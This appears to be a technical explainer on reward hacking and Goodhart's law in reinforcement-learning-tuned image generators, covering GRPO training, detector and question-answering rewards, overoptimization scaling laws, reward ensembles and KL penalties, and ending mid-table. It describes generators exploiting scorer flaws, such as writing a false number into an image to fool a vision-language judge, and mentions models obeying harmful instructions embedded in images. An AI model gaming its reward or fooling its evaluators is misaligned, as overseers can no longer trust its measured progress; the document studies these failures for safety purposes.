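# Reward-tuned image generators as a test of Goodhart's law

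## How image generators are rewarded for following a prompt

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. These generators draw single objects well but have long struggled with compositional prompts, which combine particular objects, counts, colours or spatial relations, such as "four giraffes" or "a bench left of a bear". Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) tested the open models of the time in *GENEVAL*, and the best model placed two objects as requested in only 15% of its images.

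Reinforcement learning can train much of this weakness away. An automatic scorer rates the generator's images, and training adjusts the generator to produce more of what scores well. The scorer stands in for a person looking at the picture, which makes it subject to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Language models trained on automatic scores have the same problem, but it is easier to observe in image generators because a person can count the giraffes in a picture at a glance, while checking a long answer takes effort.

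### From noise to image, and from score to update

Diffusion models and their close relatives, flow models, make a picture by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in steps. They learn to do so from pictures that someone has deliberately spoiled. For a flow model the recipe mixes a real image x₀ with pure noise x₁ in a known proportion,

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁,

and the network learns to predict, from the mixture and the prompt, the direction that leads from the image to the noise. To generate a new picture, a sampler begins at t = 1, where there is only noise, and follows the predicted direction backwards until it reaches t = 0.

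*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats this chain of steps as a series of decisions. At each step, the state is the prompt and the current noisy image, and the action is the slightly cleaner image that comes next. The reward is given only once, for the finished image. Reinforcement learning needs variation to discover which steps lead to higher rewards, but an ordinary flow sampler is deterministic after the initial noise is chosen. Liu and colleagues therefore add random noise at every step and adjust the direction of each update so that the distribution of images at each time matches the ordinary sampler's.

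They also cut the number of steps from 40 to 10 during training to save computation. The 10-step images have drifting colours and blurred detail, but this doesn't harm the learning because the method only compares images with each other. The scorer therefore rates lower-quality images in training than users get from the finished model, which uses 40 steps.

The comparison rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came from language-model training. For each prompt the generator makes a group of images, 24 of them in Flow-GRPO, and the scorer gives image i a reward rᵢ. The image's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

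Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If a group of four images has rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is about 0.18, and the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the denoising steps that led to the first image more probable and those that led to the last one less probable, with a limit on the size of each update. Every step of an image gets the same advantage, whether it set the layout of the scene or added detail to the grass.

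Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies small differences in reward. A group with rewards 0.96, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.94 produces exactly the same advantages as the group above. Four images that a person would call equally good thus push the generator as hard as a missing giraffe does, towards whatever the scorer happened to rate higher. The signal vanishes only when all the rewards are equal. The recipe has nonetheless spread quickly. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a survey by Liu, He and Li (2026), counts over 200 papers that extend it since mid-2025.

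### Rewards from an object detector

Ghosh and colleagues built GenEval as a benchmark for comparing finished generators, and others later turned its scorer into a training reward. Its 553 prompts come from templates such as "a photo of [NUMBER] [OBJECT]s", filled with 80 everyday object classes, eleven colours, the numbers two to four and four relative positions. The prompts cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, the colour of one object, the relative position of two objects, and attribute binding, where each of two objects must have its own colour.

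Scoring starts with Mask2Former, an object detector that gives each object it recognises a box, an outline and a confidence value. The pipeline keeps detections with a confidence above 0.3 and checks that the requested kinds of object are present. For prompts that name only one or two objects, this is the only check.

For counting prompts, the number of detected objects must match the prompt exactly. The confidence threshold rises to 0.9 for these prompts because the detector tends to produce many extra low-confidence boxes when several objects of the same kind appear together.

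To check an object's colour, the pipeline crops the image to the object's box and paints everything outside its outline grey. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, then picks the best fit among captions like "a photo of a brown giraffe", one for each candidate colour. To check position, the pipeline compares the centres of the two objects' boxes. A bench counts as left of a bear if its centre is far enough to the left of the bear's, and the minimum distance grows with the size of the boxes. The image scores 1 if every requested element is right and 0 otherwise.

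Ghosh and colleagues list several ways this goes wrong on ordinary images. Overlapping objects of the same type can merge into one box, background colour showing through a hole in an object affects the colour check, and the detector makes mistakes on clip art because it was trained mainly on photographs.

An all-or-nothing score makes a poor training signal on hard prompts, since a group in which every image fails has no spread and therefore no advantages. Flow-GRPO keeps the detector and softens the verdict. For colour and position prompts, an image earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is right as well. For counting, the reward is

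r = 1 − |generated − requested| / requested.

If a prompt asks for four giraffes, an image with three giraffes scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. An image with five also scores 0.75, one with two scores 0.5, and one with none scores 0. GenEval itself would score all of these images 0.

In this formula, "generated" means the number of boxes the detector reports, which may differ from the number of giraffes in the picture. The formula also doesn't measure what is inside or around the boxes. An image of four giraffes with five legs each scores 1 if the detector still classes them as giraffes, and so does an image of four well-formed giraffes in front of a grey-green smear. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their scorer, which can verify how many people an image contains but not how many fingers each hand has.

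*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows what such gaps can lead to, using a related reward that checks the spelling of text in the image. After training on it, a generator asked for a storefront with a given word on its sign produced noisy, unrealistic pictures with blurry backgrounds. If a plain background makes the scored object even slightly easier to recognise, the group comparison will favour it, and no other term in the reward counteracts this. Without such an advantage, leaving the background out of the reward would not be enough to ruin it.

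### Rewards from questions about the image

A detector with 80 classes cannot check whether a dog is wet. For prompts that specify such details, researchers use visual question answering (VQA) models, which answer questions about an image. A VQA reward is computed from these answers. The two main ways to compute it both began as evaluation metrics, as GenEval did.

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to break the prompt into elements. "A photo of three dogs" gives "photo", "three" and "dogs". For each element, the language model writes two multiple-choice questions, one whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is the element itself. For "three", these are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?". A separate question-answering model then answers each question from the text of the prompt alone, and the pipeline drops any question where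 the two models' answers differ. A visual question-answering (VQA) model answers the remaining questions from the image, and the score is the share it gets right.

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, put the entire prompt into one question instead of splitting it. Their reward, VQAScore, is the probability that a VQA model answers "Yes" to "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no". They object to splitting because it can lose track of which person a description applies to. From "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", one splitting method produced the question "is the someone happy?", which can be answered "yes" even if the wrong person is happy.

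The choice of scoring method affects what a generator can exploit. A share of correct answers changes in steps, and one can look up which question an image failed. With a probability, which varies continuously, two images with the same content will almost never tie, and the group formula then enlarges the small difference between them to the size of a large one. It is also hard to tell why a single number for the whole prompt rose. Neither method checks a giraffe's legs unless the prompt mentions them, although the single probability may respond to an odd-looking giraffe in ways that nobody specified.

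### Goodhart's law and the hackable proxy

In a 1975 piece on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of artificial agents, quotes him and adopts four mechanisms for this effect from the researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

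In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so picking the highest scores partly means picking errors. In the extremal form, optimization goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the other two forms as causal, where the measure and goal are correlated but neither causes the other, and adversarial, where someone sets out to game the measure.

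The extremal form of Goodhart's law fits image training closely. Ghosh and colleagues set the detector's thresholds by comparing its results with human annotations of 1,200 images, which came from two generators and a collection of real pictures. Neither generator had been trained to score well on the detector. A generator trained against the detector for thousands of updates produces different kinds of images, and the detector's results may not match human annotations of those.

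The proxy reward is the automatic score that training maximizes. The gold standard is the judgment that the proxy stands in for, which ideally comes from careful human ratings but in practice often comes from another model. A held-out evaluator is a scorer that was not used to train the model, choose which version to keep, or tune the method. The last condition is easy to break. For example, a method by He and colleagues uses two small scorers to decide which images in a batch to penalize. Neither scorer is the reward, but because the method relies on them, neither counts as held out for it.

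Reward hacking means exploiting flaws or gaps in a proxy reward to score higher on it while doing worse on the true objective. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across all possible randomized policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions, here the generator), a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. By that standard every useful proxy is hackable, so the label does little to distinguish one from another.

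Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measure against the starting policy instead. A reward qualifies as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on what the starting policy does. Write J(π, R) for the average true reward R that policy π earns, J(π, P) for its average proxy reward, and π₀ for the starting policy. The proxy is hackable if

J(π, R) < J(π₀, R) for some π that maximizes J(π, P).

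In words, some policy that maximizes the proxy reward scores lower than the starting model on the true reward. The starting model is a natural threshold because a designer who ends up below it would have done better not to train at all. A mediocre policy that still beats the starting model does not count.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. When trained on speed alone, the cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic moved freely, and the true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. He and colleagues apply almost the same definition to image generators.

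The usual defence is a KL penalty, a training term that charges the model for moving away from its starting distribution. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) With a penalty of strength β, as He and colleagues note, the best possible generator produces an image x with probability proportional to

π₀(x) · exp(P(x)/β).

If two images were equally likely before tuning and their proxy scores differ by 0.25, the higher-scoring one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 0.25, and about 148 times as likely at β = 0.05. With a weak penalty, a small scoring error can therefore almost entirely determine which of the two the model produces. A strong penalty reduces this effect, but it also discourages changes that would improve the starting model.

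There is also a theoretical reason to expect that staying close helps. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where r is the correlation between the two rewards under the starting policy, the gains are in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, and χ² is another measure of the distance the policy has moved. With a perfect correlation the subtracted term disappears. With a weaker one, the proxy gain has to outrun the distance before it guarantees anything. They argue for penalizing χ² in place of KL, because KL charges comparatively little for outputs that the starting model would hardly ever have produced.

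### Shortfall, reversal, and two meanings of "worse"

Suppose that over a training run the proxy score rises from 0.60 to 0.95, while the gold score, which careful raters give the same images on the same scale, rises from 0.60 to 0.75. This is a shortfall, because the gold score rises by less than the proxy suggests. Now suppose instead that the gold score reaches 0.75 halfway through the run and then falls to 0.70 while the proxy keeps rising. That fall is a reversal. The generator is still better than at the start, so the run does not meet the formal definition of hacking, which requires the gold score to end below 0.60. Reports of "reward hacking" in image generation do not always make clear which of these happened. A reversal is a reason to stop earlier or penalize drift, whereas with a plain shortfall further training may still be worthwhile.

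In theory, the strength of Goodhart's law depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus a random error. If the error follows a normal distribution, the law holds only very weakly. If extreme errors are common enough that the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest values of the measure. This analysis applies to selection from a fixed distribution, but training changes the distribution.

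*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes optimization geometrically. It treats the achievable policies as points in a many-sided solid, where the proxy reward and the true reward each increase steadily in one direction. If the two directions roughly agree, increasing the proxy also increases the true reward. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to change direction to keep increasing the proxy, and the true reward may then stop rising or fall.

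Which of these a study finds also depends on what its gold score measures. Prompt correctness is whether the image shows what the prompt asks for, as a careful person would judge it. Image quality is realism, coherence and appeal, apart from the prompt. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction when they sort earlier metrics into those for image quality and those for the match between image and text. The image of four five-legged giraffes is correct because the prompt asks for four giraffes, but its quality is poor. If the fourth giraffe is only a tawny blur that the detector counts as a giraffe, the image is incorrect, even if the rest of it looks good.

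Flow-GRPO defines reward hacking as reward that rises while image quality or diversity declines, and checks for it with four automatic quality and preference scores on a separate set of prompts. This is a reasonable test for blurred backgrounds, but it does not recount the objects in each picture, so a generator that had learned to exploit the object counter's errors could pass if its pictures were otherwise attractive.

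## Measuring overoptimization with a proxy and a gold reward model

Distinguishing a shortfall from a reversal requires gold scores at many points along a run, and careful human ratings are too expensive to collect that often. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaces human raters with a large reward model, a neural network that scores answers and is trained to predict which of two a person would prefer. The experiment uses language models, but it shows what an image experiment would have to measure.

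### A reward model in place of the raters

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train language models to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues generated pairs of answers to the same prompt and labeled the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons, kept a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Because the gold model's scores are the ground truth here, any disagreement between the two models is an error of the proxy, whereas with human raters it might also come from a careless rater.

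The policy was a GPT-3 language model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human-written answers. Gao and colleagues optimized it against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning updates the policy's weights. For this they used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which resembles GRPO but trains an extra network to estimate expected rewards. They turned on the KL penalty only in the runs that tested it.

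Both methods move the output away from the starting policy, and the KL divergence measures how far. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms):

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Selecting the best of n answers makes an answer that outscores a fraction u of the policy's answers n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected answers gives the formula. The distance grows slowly with n, from 1.8 nats at n = 16 to 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000.

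One of the prompts was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a passable answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores for single prompts fluctuate like this, and a smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

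### The two curves and their peaks

On average the gold score rises at first and later falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and the starting policy's score set to zero, Gao and colleagues fitted

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

where R is the gold score and a and b are constants with separate values for each method. They found these forms by trial and error, not from a theory. The best-of-n form did pass a real test, though: they settled on it with data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

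For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score is a − 2bd, so the score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). It returns to its starting value of zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. That is a KL of 6.25 nats, which requires an n of about 1,400. Returning to zero would require 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples per prompt. With numbers like these, best-of-n could show a reversal, but it would be impractical to run it until the result was worse than the starting policy.

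For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is a − b − b ln d. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b times d, and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times the peak distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, which are again invented values, the score peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5 (20 nats) and returns to zero at 148 nats. As Gao and colleagues note, the formula can't be right near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

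*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the reinforcement-learning curve in methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL.

KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL for the same effect, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores early on, then peaked at a higher gold score.

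### Better proxies, more labels, and the KL penalty

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and later peaks. Under reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient a fit every proxy size, and only b shrank as the proxies grew. The peak depends exponentially on a/b, so a modest drop in b changes it substantially. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak gold score from 1.8 to 3.1 and moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats.

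More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different labels improved the gold score substantially, while training on the same labels four times made no difference to it.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only a quarter. In a simplified model, they also prove that the gold gain cannot exceed a constant times the square root of either the KL or, roughly, ln M, whichever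 is smaller. Once the KL exceeds roughly ln M, moving further from the starting policy therefore adds risk and no benefit. The square root is less certain, because plain ln M fitted slightly better with noisy labels and the smallest proxy. They also did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

In a comparison of just two policy sizes, the larger, more capable policy did not exploit the proxy faster. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical.

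At any given distance from the starting policy, runs with the widely used KL penalty reached a higher proxy score than runs without it, but not a measurably higher gold score. The penalty just kept the policy from moving as far, which Gao and colleagues liken to early stopping. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Liu and colleagues, however, report that the penalty and early stopping were not equivalent for image generators.

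### Several proxies at once

If one reward model overrates an answer by accident, another may not. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment with open models, including a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and trained five proxies on the same labels with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

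Suppose that the five proxies all give one answer a score of 2, and give another answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. Both answers have a mean score of 2, so a policy trained on the mean alone can exploit the faulty proxy that gave the 6. Using the lowest score instead gives 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Subtracting half the variance from the mean gives 2 and 0, because the variance is 0 for the first answer and 4 for the second.

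The experiments supported this. Coste and colleagues also tested the methods with a quarter of the labels flipped, since human annotators disagree roughly that often. In best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the gold score never began to fall under the lowest-score and variance rules, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were up to 30% higher than with single proxies on clean labels and up to 75% higher on noisy ones. Under PPO, the two cautious rules only reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed it. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which clearly lowered the gold score.

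An ensemble can only catch errors on which its members disagree. Five detectors trained on the same photographs may all mistake the same tan blur for a giraffe, in which case neither the minimum nor the variance of their scores will reveal the error.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Gao and colleagues use the four kinds of Goodhart effect that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish to interpret the two fitted constants.

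Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than noise. Suppose a detector miscounts at random when leaves hide part of an animal. If one generates a hundred images for "four giraffes" and keeps the highest-scoring ones, some of the winners will be images with three giraffes and a lucky miscount. When the gold score and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

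Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold score. If the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, the factor is 3/4. It is never negative, so this kind of noise can produce a shortfall but not a reversal. Gao and colleagues connect it with the constant a, the initial rate of gain.

In extremal Goodhart, outputs leave the range where the proxy was accurate. This is the danger for GenEval's confidence thresholds once a generator trains against the detector. Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to be mainly responsible for the constant b, and hence for the decline. This is their interpretation of the curves, which they did not test separately, but it is consistent with b shrinking as proxies improve.

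In causal Goodhart, the proxy rewards a feature that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, images of simple scenes might tend to be sharp and also show the right number of objects. A generator rewarded for sharpness can then learn to sharpen cluttered scenes without getting the number of objects right any more often. On a graph, this would look much like regressional Goodhart.

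Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who games the measure on purpose. For example, a company that knew a leaderboard used GenEval's detector could add a pattern to its images to trigger extra boxes. A generator that comes across such a pattern during training has no intention of gaming the measure, so this is extremal Goodhart, even if the image looks like a deliberate attack. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for deliberate manipulation and cautioned that their curves may not hold for models capable of it.

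### When a short distance gives no protection

Both curves suggest that a policy close to its starting point is fairly safe. However, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from that point, can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

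Suppose that under the starting policy the chance of a proxy error above t is 1/t², and that a second policy behaves the same way except that once in a thousand times it produces an output with an error above one million. Such outputs have a probability of 10⁻¹² under the starting policy, so the KL divergence between the two policies is at most 0.001 × ln(10¹²), or about 0.03 nats. Errors above one million average two million with this tail, so the average proxy score rises by about 2,000. The true reward hardly changes, because 999 outputs in a thousand are the same as before. Producing even larger errors, less often, can make the KL divergence as small and the proxy gain as large as one likes. A penalty proportional to the KL divergence cannot prevent this, but it would if the errors were normally distributed, because the KL divergence would then grow with the square of t and the proxy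 gain only in proportion to t.

This proves only that such policies exist. Training might not find them, because an algorithm that compares 24 images per prompt will practically never draw an output with a probability of 10⁻¹² and would have to approach it gradually. The argument also doesn't apply to many compositional rewards. GenEval's score and VQAScore lie between 0 and 1, and the average of any such score can change by at most √(KL/2), which is 0.12 at 0.03 nats. Learned preference scores with no upper limit have no such guarantee.

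### What an image version would need

Repeating the experiment with images would require a fixed proxy, a fixed gold standard, a series of proxies that range in quality, and a measure of the tuned generator's distance from the original.

The proxy has to stay fixed because updating it changes the curve. If researchers retrain the proxy k times at equal distances, and if a and b stay the same and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a gold score that is b·d·ln k higher. A run in which the proxy changes halfway through therefore doesn't measure how exploitable either version was.

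Using proxies of varying quality controls for the possibility that a generator might deteriorate under any long training, whatever the reward. If the decline comes later as the proxy improves, the proxy's errors are the more likely cause. Off-the-shelf scorers make a poor series because a detector and a question-answering model, for example, differ in what they check as well as in how well they check it. A study closer to the original design would use a large vision-language model to compare pairs of images, then train small scorers on 2,000, 20,000 and 100,000 of those comparisons.

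The distance is awkward to measure. At each step of Flow-GRPO's noisy sampler, the next image follows a normal distribution whose mean depends on the network and whose variance does not. The KL between two normal distributions with equal variance is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. For a step of length Δt this gives

KL at time t = (Δt/2) · (σ_t(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ_t)² · ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²,

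where σ_t is the amount of noise the sampler adds, and v_θ and v_ref are the directions that the trained and the starting network predict from the same noisy image. Adding up the steps, averaged over paths that the trained generator takes, gives the KL between whole denoising paths. *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) uses a weighted sum of this form as a penalty for a video model.

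Users see only the last image of each path, however, and the KL between the distributions of final images has no closed form. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) therefore uses the sum over steps as an upper bound. The bound can be very loose because it includes changes to intermediate steps that don't affect the distribution of final images. For example, suppose a "picture" is a single number that starts at 0 and receives random noise of variance 1 in each of two steps. The starting model adds only this noise, while the trained model also adds 1 in the first step and subtracts 1 in the second. Each step contributes a KL of 1/2, so the paths are 1 nat apart, yet the final numbers have the same distribution and a KL of 0.

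The KL also depends on the sampler. When σ_t is small, the 1/σ_t term dominates, so halving the noise roughly quadruples the KL even though the networks are the same. Distances from two image studies are comparable only if both studies use the same noise level and steps.

### Best-of-n search with image scorers

Best-of-n avoids most of this trouble, because its KL formula applies to final images as well as to text. But the formula assumes that no two candidates tie, and GenEval scores each image either 0 or 1. If a quarter of a generator's images pass, even unlimited sampling can only ensure that every selected image passes. That is a KL distance of ln 4, or 1.4 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000. Once nearly every batch contains a passing image, more samples add no optimization pressure, and any later reversal can't be observed. A continuous score such as VQAScore doesn't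 have this limit.

A limited literature search found no image study that both uses a compositional scorer to pick images and plots a held-out score against KL, or against n over a wide range. Several studies include parts of this design.

*GenAI-Bench* (2024) has the right kind of scorer and human judges. Picking the candidate with the highest VQAScore improved human ratings two to three times as much as picking by other metrics. Picking by CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well an image matches its caption, often left the ratings unchanged or lowered them. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) does vary n, the number of candidates, testing 16, 64 and 256 with five reward models. In its sample images, those picked using the vision-language model BLIP-2 get worse as n grows, and some picked using other reward models show objects that are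 only partly visible. These few examples aren't enough to estimate how common such reversals are.

The most detailed search experiments come from Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. For each result, they generated 64 candidate images with FLUX.1-dev, chose one with a general scorer, and evaluated it on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark with separate automatic checks for attributes, positions and numbers. Choosing by ImageReward, a model of human preferences, raised the score for spatial relations from 0.24 to 0.32 and the score for numbers from 0.62 to 0.68. Choosing by an aesthetic score left the numbers score unchanged and lowered the textures score from 0.63 to 0.58.

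Ma and colleagues call such side effects "verifier hacking". On another prompt set the losses were small: picking by the aesthetic score lowered CLIPScore by about 2%, and vice versa. They attribute this to search never altering the generator, so every selected image is one it could have produced anyway. Their only curve over growing budgets for FLUX.1-dev uses a mix of general scorers to pick images. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) went up to 195 candidates but again compared scorers at a single n. It found the least hacking on compositional tasks with ImageReward and the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision.

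On the training side, *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) plots held-out scores against the training reward, much as Gao and colleagues compare proxy and gold rewards. However, its rewards are aesthetic and preference scores, not compositional ones. *PRDP* (2024), which uses an aesthetic reward, and *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), which uses ImageReward, have the same limitation. Both vary the strength of a KL penalty and track measures other than the training reward.

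*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares search with reinforcement learning on GenEval's reward. The trained generator beat the best of 16 images from the untrained generator by 6 to 14 points, depending on which vision-language model picked the best image. A judge can create part of such a lead by passing correct images from one method more often than from the other. Among images that people had marked as correct, detector-based judges passed 56–70% of those from best-of-16 but 81–86% of those from the trained generator. If both methods were right 80% of the time, and the detector passed 60% of the correct images from best-of-16 and 85% of those from the trained generator, their scores would be 48% and 68%, a 20-point lead with no difference in prompt correctness. The most likely explanation for the gap in pass rates is that training taught the generator to draw objects in the way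 the detector recognises best. In that case, the detector's score can exaggerate progress even when every image it passes is correct.

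## Rewards from question-answering models: a fooled judge and a second judge

An object detector only reports boxes around objects, while a vision-language model answers questions about the whole picture, including any writing in it. This makes the vision-language model a more flexible judge for compositional prompts, but it also gives a generator more ways to fool it. The obvious safeguard is to have a second model judge the same images.

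### Writing the number instead of drawing it

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treated denoising as a chain of decisions two years before Flow-GRPO did. Its method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 in rounds of 256 images. DDPO compared each image's reward with a running average for the same prompt, which serves the same purpose as GRPO's comparison within a group. The researchers looked at the images and picked the last version of the model before it began to deteriorate, instead of using a KL penalty.

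They computed the prompt-following reward in two stages. First, they gave the image to LLaVA, a vision-language model, with the question "what is happening in this image?", and LLaVA wrote a short description. They then compared this description with the prompt using BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, in its recall version, which measures how well the description covers the words of the prompt. If the prompt is "six turtles" and LLaVA's description mentions six turtles, the reward is high, regardless of how LLaVA arrived at the number six.

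This worked on prompts that combined 45 animals with three activities. The original model never successfully depicted "a dolphin riding a bike", but during training the images came to match such prompts much more closely. Nearly all of them also became more like cartoons or artwork, although nobody had asked for that style. Black and colleagues suggest that pictures of animals doing everyday human activities may mostly be cartoons in the original training data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. If the second explanation is right, the style changed because of a weakness in the judge.

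On prompts of the form "n animals", the generator took a shortcut by writing something like the requested number into the picture, and LLaVA's description then contained that number. Black and colleagues give the example of an image of eight turtles with "sixx ttutttas" written above them. This is an unplanned typographic attack, in which text in an image misleads a model about what the image shows. In the terms Gao and colleagues borrow, it looks like extremal Goodhart, since ordinary photographs of turtles rarely have the wrong number written across them.

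This example of reward hacking is easier to confirm than most. People can disagree about whether a brown smudge counts as a fourth giraffe, but anyone can see that an image has eight turtles instead of the requested six. The writing also shows how the generator got its reward, which a rising score alone would not.

However, Black and colleagues don't report how many images contained writing, or how often the generator drew the right number before and after training. Without these figures, we can't tell whether the gold score fell or just failed to rise with the proxy. If Stable Diffusion almost never drew six turtles when asked to, adding a false label to a wrong picture barely reduced prompt correctness, and the gold score stayed flat while the proxy rose. If it had often drawn six and then stopped, the gold score fell. Only in the second case would the run meet the formal definition of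 hacking.

Black and colleagues did use a second scorer in another experiment. They trained a model on four prompts, including "four wolves in the park", with the preference model ImageReward as the reward, and also scored the images with an aesthetic predictor. Within 25,000 scored images, the aesthetic score for the wolves began to drop, though not severely. The drop suggests that image quality may have been declining, but an aesthetic predictor doesn't count wolves, so their number may have become more or less accurate at the same time.

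Newer vision-language models still act on text in pictures. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) reports that four of them complied with harmful instructions written in images in 8% to 76% of cases at the most effective font size. Obeying written instructions is a different failure from miscounting, but anyone who plans to use such a model as a reward can test it directly for the turtle problem by writing wrong numbers on pictures whose contents they know and asking the model to count.

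### Filtering with one judge and checking with another

A detector that recognised turtles would have returned eight boxes for the turtle picture, with or without the writing. So an evaluator with different weaknesses can expose an error that the training judge misses. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2023) ran such a check in *DreamSync*, with both a second model and human evaluators.

They filtered the generator's images instead of using reinforcement learning. Following the TIFA recipe, a language model wrote 28,250 prompts and an average of about 8.5 questions for each. The generator, SDXL, made eight images per prompt, and the vision-language model BLIP-2 answered the questions from each image. For an image to pass, at least 90% of BLIP-2's answers had to be correct, and the image also had to reach a minimum score from VILA, an aesthetic predictor. With eight or nine questions, one wrong answer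 gives 87.5% or 88.9%, so for a typical prompt every answer had to be correct.

Only 20% to 30% of prompts produced an image that passed. If several images for a prompt passed, Sun and colleagues kept the one with the highest aesthetic score. They fine-tuned the generator on the 2,000 to 3,000 images they kept and repeated the process twice with the improved generator.

They then evaluated the result on two benchmarks. The first was TIFA's own set of prompts, where either BLIP-2 or another model, PaLI, answered the questions. The second was DSG-1k, a set of 1,060 prompts from sources not used in training. PaLI and three human raters answered each of its questions, and a rater's "unsure" counted as half a point.

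| Prompts | Who answered | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
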